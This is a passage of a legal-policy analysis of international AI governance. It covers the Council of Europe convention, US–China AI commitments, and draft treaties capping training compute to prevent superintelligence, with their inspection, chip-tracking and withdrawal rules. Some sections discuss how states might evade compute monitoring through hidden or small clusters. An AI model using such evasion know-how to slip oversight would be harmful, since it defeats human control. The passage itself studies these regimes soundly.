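To enter into force, the convention needs ratifications from five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch database listed twenty states and the European Union as signatories, but only the European Union had ratified. It did so on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), after the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states, since the Union is not one. If all four came in mid-December 2026, the convention would enter into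 force on 1 April 2027.

China has not signed the convention. Because it took no part in the negotiations, it could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified. It therefore still has a signatory's duty not to defeat the convention's purpose. President Trump's general opposition to global AI rules probably did not end that duty, because his remarks did not name the convention. In any case, the duty restricts the United States little, since an American training run could hardly defeat the purpose of a treaty that excludes most research.

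### What Washington and Beijing announced in September

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have dealt with each other outside this treaty. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry afterwards confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. The presidents met again in Washington in September, and each government published its own account of the results.

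*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese accounts. The American account comes from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Both accounts record a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and expected the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council called it AI and expected the exchange "in" November. According to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026), the White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text did not adopt it.

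Both accounts omitted details that matter more than these differences. The Greek technology publication InfoCom notes in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the channel had no starting date, and that it was unclear which incidents it covers and what information each side must share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Opening a few government files would count under Triolo's threshold but might go unreported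 under Chan's.

### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the White House the next day, Trump said they had agreed "to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific in a television interview that day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These versions differ in scope. The first would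 cover a system that chooses which radar station to jam, but the last would not, because jamming one station is not a major operation.

The Chinese record is more cautious. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the official Xinhua news agency, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article mentions neither joint guardrails nor an agreement on military decisions. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which covers Trump's press conference, reports his view that the two countries *could* work together on safeguards, not that they had agreed to do so.

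VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), from a meeting with the Russian president on the same day, has four points, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and none mentions AI. The omission is only weak evidence, since Trump and Xi had no obvious reason to put a bilateral understanding into a declaration with Russia. The status of that declaration was also uncertain at first. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* cites *The Guardian*, which could not tell whether it was a joint declaration or a Chinese communiqué.

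In November 2024, Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This point was narrower, but the record is clearer because both governments published that sentence in their accounts of the meeting.

### Telling a treaty from a political commitment

A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty or only a political commitment. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the minutes of a meeting were a treaty. Qatar and Bahrain disputed several islands and their maritime boundary. In December 1990, their foreign ministers and Saudi Arabia's signed minutes in Doha that provided for Saudi mediation until May 1991 and allowed the parties to take the dispute to the Court after that. When Qatar filed a case, Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations.

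Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to make a binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have let him make one on territory with immediate effect. The Court rejected the objection by fifteen votes to one. It looked at the terms of the minutes and the circumstances in which the ministers drew them up. The minutes created legal rights and duties because they listed commitments the governments had accepted, rather than just summarising a discussion. A minister who had signed such a text could not later claim that he had intended only a political understanding.

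A signature helps to establish that a document is a treaty, but it is not essential. In the *Aegean Sea* case of 1978, the International Court of Justice considered an unsigned communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had issued to the press. The Court accepted that a joint communiqué can be a treaty, but found that this one did not commit either government to let the other bring their dispute before the Court unilaterally.

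The September accounts are the US–China documents most likely to count as a treaty on AI. Both governments reported, in nearly identical words, that they had agreed to establish a channel, and a court could treat that as a commitment rather than a summary of talks. But they issued separate documents, signed no common text, and left open what either must do when an incident occurs. The better reading is that they made a political commitment rather than a legally binding one. Even if a court found a duty to set up the channel, it would have no agreed threshold for deciding whether either government had wrongly failed to report an incident.

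The Shenzhen statements are further from a treaty because no common text exists. The Vienna Convention applies only to written treaties, but its Article 3 leaves open that an oral agreement may be binding. Proving one would require evidence that Xi accepted definite terms. Bessent's account comes from one side and varies within a single interview. China's public silence about it adds little evidence of acceptance, especially since China's own account records a more general position.

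If the promises are political, a government that breaks them does not violate international law. The other side can protest, end the dialogue or refuse to sell more chips where no treaty requires the sale, but it cannot take countermeasures, because these require a prior breach of law. The promises may still be useful. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, but that the September results might be close to the most their relationship allowed.

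### When one leader's statement binds a state

A state can also bind itself by making a public statement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France did not take part in the proceedings, but in 1974 its president and ministers announced that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that these statements bound France and so left no dispute to decide.

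The Court held that a public statement can create a legal obligation if the state making it intends to be bound. No other state has to accept it or promise anything in return. But the Court also said it would narrowly interpret any statement in which a state limits its own freedom.

Critics doubt that France intended to be legally bound. Judge de Castro, who dissented, thought the French government regarded its statements as political. If judges find intent too readily, leaders may become reluctant to make public assurances. Interpreting such promises strictly reduces this danger. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because its 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

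The International Law Commission set out the tests for a binding declaration in ten guiding principles in 2006. The statement must be public and show a will to be bound, and its terms must be clear and specific. Judges also consider the circumstances and other states' reactions. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always bind their state, while other officials can do so only within their area of authority. A declaration cannot impose obligations on another state unless that state clearly accepts them. A state may not revoke its declaration arbitrarily.

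Trump had the authority to bind the United States and spoke in public, but his statement did not create a legal obligation because "some joint guardrails" does not identify anything the United States must do or stop doing. The statement also describes a plan for two countries, and he could not commit China to it. The 1986 *Frontier Dispute* case between Burkina Faso and Mali is a close parallel. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's decision about the border. A chamber of the International Court of Justice found no binding promise, partly because the two governments could easily have made a reciprocal agreement if they wanted to be bound.

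Bessent's statement is more specific, but his authority is doubtful. He had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, so he could perhaps speak for the United States about that, but a treasury secretary does not normally make decisions on military operations. He was also reporting an agreement between two presidents, not promising that the United States would keep humans in charge whatever China did. The statement therefore probably does not bind the United States and certainly does not bind China.

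State A could bind itself by being more precise. Suppose its president announces to the United Nations that State A "will not transfer the weights to any government until State B's experts have tested the model", and calls this a legal undertaking. State B could rely on that promise without signing anything. If the president said only that State A would handle the weights responsibly, State B would gain no new right.

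### What governments want

The United States opposes binding global limits. Shortly before he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. His announcement of joint guardrails a day later does not necessarily contradict this, because a government can reject rules made by many countries and still accept a bargain with its main rival, particularly if it can negotiate the terms without other countries.

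Xi has called for more laws, technological monitoring, and systems for early warning and emergency response, and has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. These statements favour regulation but do not propose an international cap on training. Asia Times (2026) reported that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, in July 2026. Before the September summit, Trump claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi's remarks at the White House about managing AI for good are hard to reconcile with that claim.

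The European Union has gone furthest in accepting binding rules, by ratifying the convention and passing its AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Training State A's model would take a hundred times that many operations, so the company would have to meet these duties to sell it in the Union. The Act does not prohibit training a larger model, and it is European law rather than a treaty that binds State A.

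Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks. Canada signed the convention in February 2025 but had not ratified it by October 2026, and neither had other smaller signatories, including Iceland, Moldova and Uruguay. Signing is evidence of political support, but a government that has not ratified the convention has not yet accepted its duties.

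In 2023 more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a treaty could restrict how State C's army uses a model, but it would not stop State A from training one.

### Whether repeated statements could become custom

Customary law requires general practice that states accept as law, so repeated statements alone are not enough. The most developed common theme is human control, which Xi has invoked several times and the 2024 statement applied to nuclear weapons. Bessent claims the United States agrees on it for military uses. State B could present this as the beginning of a rule, but it would first have to define the rule. Requiring human control over nuclear launch decisions is much narrower than requiring it over every action of a military AI system, and neither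 requirement would restrict training.

State B would then need evidence that armed forces follow the rule, such as published military instructions, refusals to deploy autonomous systems and objections to other countries' systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up military decisions. He warned that, without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. If officers routinely approve whatever the software suggests, their practice would support a rule requiring human approval, but not one requiring human judgment.

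It would also need evidence that governments regard human control as a legal duty. The words "should" and "guardrails" could express policy rather than law. A foreign ministry condemning an autonomous attack as a violation of international law would be better evidence, and so would a government telling its parliament that the law required it to keep humans in control. If the two governments described their understanding as non-binding, their compliance would be weak evidence of a legal duty.

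Limits on training have even less support. A US rule that was never enforced and a Chinese draft that is not yet final both use 10^26 operations as a threshold for controlling exports of model weights. Neither measure prevents a company from training a larger model at home. Each government chose the threshold to keep its own technology from others, not because it thought international law required the restriction, although the shared number may look like common practice.

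A duty to notify other countries of dangerous incidents is a more promising candidate. It would build on the existing duty to prevent transboundary harm, and governments can comply without giving up a model. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. For AI, evidence of such a duty would include regular notices between Washington and Beijing, similar notices to countries outside their dialogue, and protests that treat a failure to notify as unlawful. If only the United States and China followed the practice, it could at most become a particular custom between them. The International Court of Justice accepted in *Right of Passage* (1960) that two states can form such a custom, but a custom between those two countries would not bind State A.

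American opposition would make a general rule harder to establish, because courts look for representative state practice and the United States hosts many of the leading developers. Trump's rejection of all "globalist regulation" is good evidence that the United States does not accept such a rule now. But that rejection may be too broad to make the country a persistent objector to a particular rule that forms later. American officials would undermine a more specific objection if they demanded that China follow the same rule as a legal obligation.

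## The draft agreement against building superintelligence

Neither the Council of Europe convention nor the US–China statements would stop State A's training run, but some researchers have drafted treaties that would. In November 2025, four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published one of the most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will to sign, so the draft is only a model for future negotiators.

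### The ban and its thresholds

Article I bars each party from developing or deploying superintelligence and requires it to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test an unbuilt model for that ability, so the draft also bans activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. Later articles define these activities mainly by how much computation they use.

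A party must report any training run above 10^22 operations before it starts, and give inspectors access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the limit on further training is 10^23 operations. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Many of these models have published weights, so Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using them but can stop large modifications.

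State A's chips perform 10^20 operations a second in total, so its run would pass all these limits on the first day:

| Limit in the draft | Level | When State A's run would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval and monitoring | 10^22 operations | After 100 seconds |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10^23 operations | After about 17 minutes, if the company started from such a model |
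| Ban on new training runs | 10^24 operations | After 2 hours 47 minutes |

The complete run would be a thousand times the size the draft allows. If State A were a party, it could not defend the run by explaining that the model was for hospitals, because Article II assumes that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence. State A could ask the coalition's technical body for an exemption. The body may approve larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

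Inspectors can enforce a limit on operations only if they know where the chips are. Each party must therefore place every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. State A's run would take them two thousand years. State A's company has about 100,000 chips of similar power, more than 6,000 times the permitted cluster.

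The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would show whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an existing one, which the draft allows. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users does, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical.

These limits would weaken without controls on research. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for a little over six years, a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as State A's. Article VIII therefore restricts research into training general-purpose models more efficiently, spreading training over many small sites, and improving AI chips. It permits research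 on specific applications such as drug discovery. Governments would penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers.

The most intrusive part of the draft bars parties from assisting prohibited research, even by teaching or publishing, so a university lecture could put a state in breach. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to share information, and a state bound by it may restrict that freedom only when necessary for an aim such as national security. A narrow ban on publishing dangerous methods might meet that test, but a ban on whole fields of computer science would be much harder to defend.

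### Who decides and who inspects

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. It decides by consensus, so each of them has a veto. The Council can also amend the agreement for all parties. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. By joining, State A would consent in advance to rules that two other governments might write later.

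A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting superintelligence. This draft would create a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states, and would let any party block an amendment to the main text. These terms would protect smaller states better but make the agreement harder to change as the technology develops.

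The consensus rule also weakens inspections in the November draft. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the Executive Council orders a "challenge inspection", but the council needs consensus to order one. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. Scher and colleagues compensate by relying on each country's intelligence services and offering asylum to whistleblowers, which might reveal a secret project but would not give foreign inspectors the right to enter the site.

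### Two other designs

Before the 2025 draft, Miotti (2023) proposed a fixed cap on training compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Under that proposal, states would regulate models trained with more than 10^21 operations and prohibit those above 10^24. The prohibition would cover developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using such a model, for civilian or military purposes.

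The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 operations, or 500 times the prohibited level. A party to the 2023 treaty would have to stop people using Grok 4, whereas the 2025 draft would let them continue. The 2023 treaty would also restrict exports more directly. If State A were a party, it could not transfer its model's weights to State C, and if State C were a party, it could not possess them. But the treaty's enforcement provisions are much less developed than the 2025 draft's. Parties report suspicious projects to the Security Council, settle disputes by peaceful means of their choice, and negotiate later about an agency to check compliance. No article deals with measures against non-parties.

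*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares earlier proposals and finds thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Its own "conditional AI safety treaty" leaves the threshold to be set and revised by government AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous abilities. Any model above the threshold would be audited during development, and states would have to pause the work if the institutes found an unacceptable risk.

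Under this treaty, State A could complete its run if the auditors were satisfied, but it is hard to decide what should satisfy them. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If auditors demanded certainty, the conditional treaty would therefore become a ban. If they accepted the usual tests, they might approve a model with dangers nobody had thought to test for.

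### Measures against states that stay out

If State A refused to join the November 2025 draft, it would be a third state, and the draft could not bind it without its consent. Under Article I, however, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" that the others take to keep non-party states from developing superintelligence. Non-parties also may not own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The parties can agree to this clause among themselves, but it has no effect as a rule for State A.

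The parties can use the clause to coordinate anything that each could lawfully do alone. They can refuse visas, end aid and share satellite images of State A's data centres. They can also stop selling it chips, since general international law contains no duty to trade. Article VI creates a presumption against exporting AI chips to non-parties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a precedent by requiring its parties to restrict trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-parties. However, if State A is a member of the World Trade Organization, the parties would need to justify the embargo under the security exception, because they cannot remove State A's trade rights through a new treaty that State A has not joined.

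The parties can also give up their own rights. Article XII permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The parties agree not to retaliate against such actions if they are necessary and proportionate, and not to regard them as aggression. If State A joined and later agreed to let inspectors disable its chips, its consent would make that lawful. But if State A never joined, the parties' agreement about what counts as aggression would not bind it or a court.

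A party could confiscate a shipment of chips in its own port under its own law, subject to its trade commitments. On the high seas, it would generally need State A's permission to stop a ship flying State A's flag. Sabotaging the company's data centre over the internet would be harder still to justify. It could be a countermeasure only if it involved no force and State A had already breached an obligation, and training the model is not in itself a breach. If State A had licensed the run without assessing the danger to other countries, a state entitled to invoke the duty to prevent transboundary harm might have a better case, but its response would have to be proportionate.

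Article XII obscures this problem by allowing action against a non-party whose activities are "in violation of" the draft's own articles, although a state cannot violate a treaty that does not bind it. Negotiators could refer instead to activities that would violate the treaty if the state were a party. That wording would specify when the parties may support one another, but still give them no right against State A. The website's version has the same defect, and its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law.

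The duty to assist creates a risk for the parties too. A party that helped with an unlawful measure would still be subject to the rule on complicity, and its promise to the other parties would be no defence. The best way to avoid this conflict is to read "reasonable measures" as lawful measures, since the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of other relevant rules of international law. A cautious party can also choose not to impede a measure rather than assist it.

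Standing aside is usually lawful, but it might not be if the measure were an act of aggression, because states have a duty to cooperate, by lawful means, to end serious breaches of peremptory rules. Article 103 of the United Nations Charter also gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. The draft cites self-defence to justify pre-emptive action, but the Charter and customary international law, not the draft, determine whether that right could ever justify force against State A.

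### Pressure to sign

The coalition can avoid these difficulties by persuading State A to join. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow if the United States and China lead. They mention security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure as rewards, and economic sanctions for governments that need stronger incentives. A treaty is not invalid just because one side negotiated from weakness, but some kinds of pressure invalidate consent.

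Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. In a well-known example from before the Charter, President Emil Hácha of Czechoslovakia placed his country under German control one night in March 1939 after German leaders threatened to bomb Prague. An accusation of such coercion needs proof. In 1973 Iceland suggested that it had made a fishing agreement with the United Kingdom under pressure from the Royal Navy. The International Court of Justice said that a treaty made under the threat of force is void, but refused to act on a vague charge without evidence.

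This rule creates a problem for the draft because Scher and colleagues regard the deterrent threat of Protective Actions as central to the agreement. Suppose the coalition threatens to bomb the data centre unless State A signs, and State A signs. If the Charter prohibited the threat, State A's consent would be void and the agreement would not bind it, though the agreement would remain valid among the other parties.

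Whether economic pressure has the same effect is disputed. During the negotiations on the Vienna Convention, nineteen developing and non-aligned states proposed defining force in Article 52 to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this definition would put many treaties in doubt. The sponsors did not press for a vote, and in 1969 the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties. The declaration is not part of the Convention and does not make a treaty void.

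An agreement obtained by threatening to withhold advanced chips would very probably be valid, even if the threat itself breached a trade treaty. The history of Article 52 favours the narrower view that only military coercion invalidates a treaty. There is a good argument for including economic coercion, because a poor country that depends on one supplier may have no more choice under an embargo than under a naval threat. But most treaties involve unequal bargaining, and a government that regretted its signature could often point to some economic pressure.

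*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, recommends pressure of this kind. It argues that China will reject any agreement to slow AI development that would leave it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", using China's need for chips to obtain a mutual deal. The United States would then be trading access to chips for restraint on both sides, whereas its present controls restrict only other countries.

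Offering more chips in return for inspections would be easier to defend legally than threatening to cut off existing supplies. China already restricts imports of the H200, so the American threat also becomes weaker in practice as Chinese companies learn to manage without American chips.

Taiwan's factories produce most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Taiwan needs a different form of consent because few governments recognise it as a state and China would object to its becoming a party. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already allows the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States.

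### Reservations and withdrawal

The November 2025 draft does not mention reservations, so State A could try to join with one. A reservation allowing one run of 10^27 operations would clearly be incompatible with the agreement's purpose. It is less clear whether a reservation to the promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions would be incompatible, since State A would still accept every limit on its own AI work. The other parties could object to that reservation. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids such disputes by prohibiting reservations to its articles, and negotiators of an AI agreement would do well to include the same prohibition.

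Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has joined a treaty can leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 allows it only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A serious breach by one party can also allow others to suspend or end the treaty. The United States cited Russian violations when it left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019.

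Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that this might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. That seems doubtful for the November draft. It includes clauses about non-parties developing AI, so a government could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Hungary, which wanted to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams in the Danube because of political, economic and environmental changes.

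Article XV of the draft gives each party the right to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This formula is common in arms control treaties, and the withdrawing state initially decides for itself whether its reasons qualify. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments still dispute whether its exit was valid. The AI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they could readily find in earlier treaties.

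The dismantling rule can be enforced to some extent even after a state withdraws. Withdrawal releases a state from future duties, but not from the consequences of breaches it committed before leaving. If State A joined, gave notice and left without dismantling its chips, the remaining parties could respond with countermeasures, which they could not do if State A had never joined. Article XV also leaves a former party exposed to Protective Actions. Having accepted that clause, State A would have a weaker objection than an outsider, but its earlier consent could not legalise an act of aggression.

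Finke proposes a much easier exit. His agreement would cap training for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the parties would have time to react if an outsider began building one.

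A four-month notice period is within the normal range for treaties, but it would be short for the states that remain in the agreement. State A's training run takes 116 days. If it had kept its chips, it could give notice, start training on the day its withdrawal took effect, and finish the model less than eight months after giving notice. Under the November draft, it would have no chips left for the run by then.

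An easy exit also has advantages, because governments are more willing to join an agreement they can leave, and a state that feels trapped may cheat instead of leaving. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found no exact test of success in them. They mainly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave early. With a fixed term and a scheduled decision, the parties would at least have to discuss what level of safety justifies more training. But developers could spend the five years preparing for the cap to end, and a government that wanted to resume training could refuse to agree on any conditions.

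### The case for and against a binding regime

A country could cheat by hiding chips in a military base or by using many small clusters that each fall below the limit. Scher and colleagues reply that the chip industry is unusually easy to monitor, since one Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it uses so much power, and they think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. Governments could therefore detect State A's run with some confidence, but they would be much less sure of detecting a small secret project that used more efficient methods.

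Critics can also object to the ban's use of a computation cap. No one knows how many operations would produce superintelligence, so a cap of 10^24 may stop harmless models and miss a dangerous one that needs less computation. Defenders accept that the number is a proxy. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. Scholefield and colleagues treat computation as an initial filter and would let experts add other measures. The cap's large advantage as a legal rule is that two hostile governments can check whether a training run exceeded it, whereas they could argue for years about whether a model was superintelligent. However, the cap must change as algorithms improve, so states have to trust whoever revises it.

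A freeze could preserve the position of the leading countries. The United States and China would control the council, keep their existing models and decide who could buy chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues answer that power over the agreement has to reflect power over the technology, that the council can admit new members, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. This answer is reasonable for China, which would have the same veto as the United States, but poor for State C, which would accept permanent inspections from two countries that can block inspections of themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats its parties unequally, but it at least obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Miotti's treaty commits states only to work towards distributing the benefits of safe AI worldwide.

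The draft would also sacrifice benefits that more capable general models might bring, such as faster medical research or higher incomes. People who would have gained from them would lose out if governments wait for decades. Scher and colleagues concede this, but point out that the draft preserves existing models and permits specialised systems. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the future benefit requires general models and how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the danger is small or that companies can manage it would choose the conditional treaty, which stops only the projects that fail an audit.

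Tracking chips and interviewing scientists would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues argue that an uncontrolled race is worse for liberty, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unprecedented power. They assume that someone could soon build such a system. A government could misuse the list of researchers as soon as the agreement took effect, so domestic courts and limits on data use would be necessary even if their fear about the race is justified.

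Finally, governments could keep their freedom for now and negotiate once the danger is clearer, but an agreement would then be harder to enforce. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. The survey measures opinion, so a sceptical government could reasonably want better evidence before it restricts an industry. In the meantime, though, chips spread to more countries, training needs less computation each year, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must monitor everyone who runs it as well as those who train new ones.

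One cautious country also cannot solve the problem alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is the best argument for a binding agreement, because each government has a reason to continue while it expects the others to. It does not prove that the limit should be 10^24 operations or that the halt should last for decades. But without some agreement, State B can rely only on State A's duty to prevent transboundary harm, which does not limit the size of State A's training run.

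## North Korea and the power of the Security Council

A coalition that cannot persuade State A to sign a treaty could turn to the United Nations Security Council. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto its decisions. The General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms. Council orders under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every UN member, including governments that never accepted the rule behind the order. In 2006 the Council ordered North Korea to obey the terms of a treaty that North Korea said it had left.

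### From membership to the first test

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1985, promising not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that it joined reluctantly, because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of help with nuclear research. It did not sign an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1992. Inspectors soon found discrepancies in its declarations, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to two more sites.

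North Korea gave notice of withdrawal the next month. The Council replied with Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider but required nothing. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, attribute the weak wording to China, since the other permanent members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty. In June 1993, one day before the notice would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it and began talks with the United States. Under a deal the following year, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

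The deal collapsed after October 2002, when American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret weapons programme. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that all but one day of the notice period had already run in 1993, and told the other parties that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons. The Council discussed the matter behind closed doors in April but only expressed concern. On 9 October 2006 North Korea announced its first nuclear test, and five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718.

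### Whether North Korea had left the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a supreme-interests clause like the one in the November 2025 draft agreement, but it requires three months' notice instead of twelve. A withdrawing state must send the notice, with its reasons, to the other parties and to the Security Council.

Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, notes that customary law arguably requires a state to use the withdrawal clause in good faith, but that the treaty does not appoint anyone to judge this. He also reads the notice period as a promise rather than a condition. On that reading, North Korea might owe reparation to a state harmed by the short notice, but it could still have left. Japan, by contrast, regarded North Korea as still bound because it had not followed the procedure, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North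 Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003). Du Preez and Potter report a more common view at the time, that the withdrawal would take effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the second announcement. This view fits the text best because it gives the other parties their full notice and still allows North Korea to leave.

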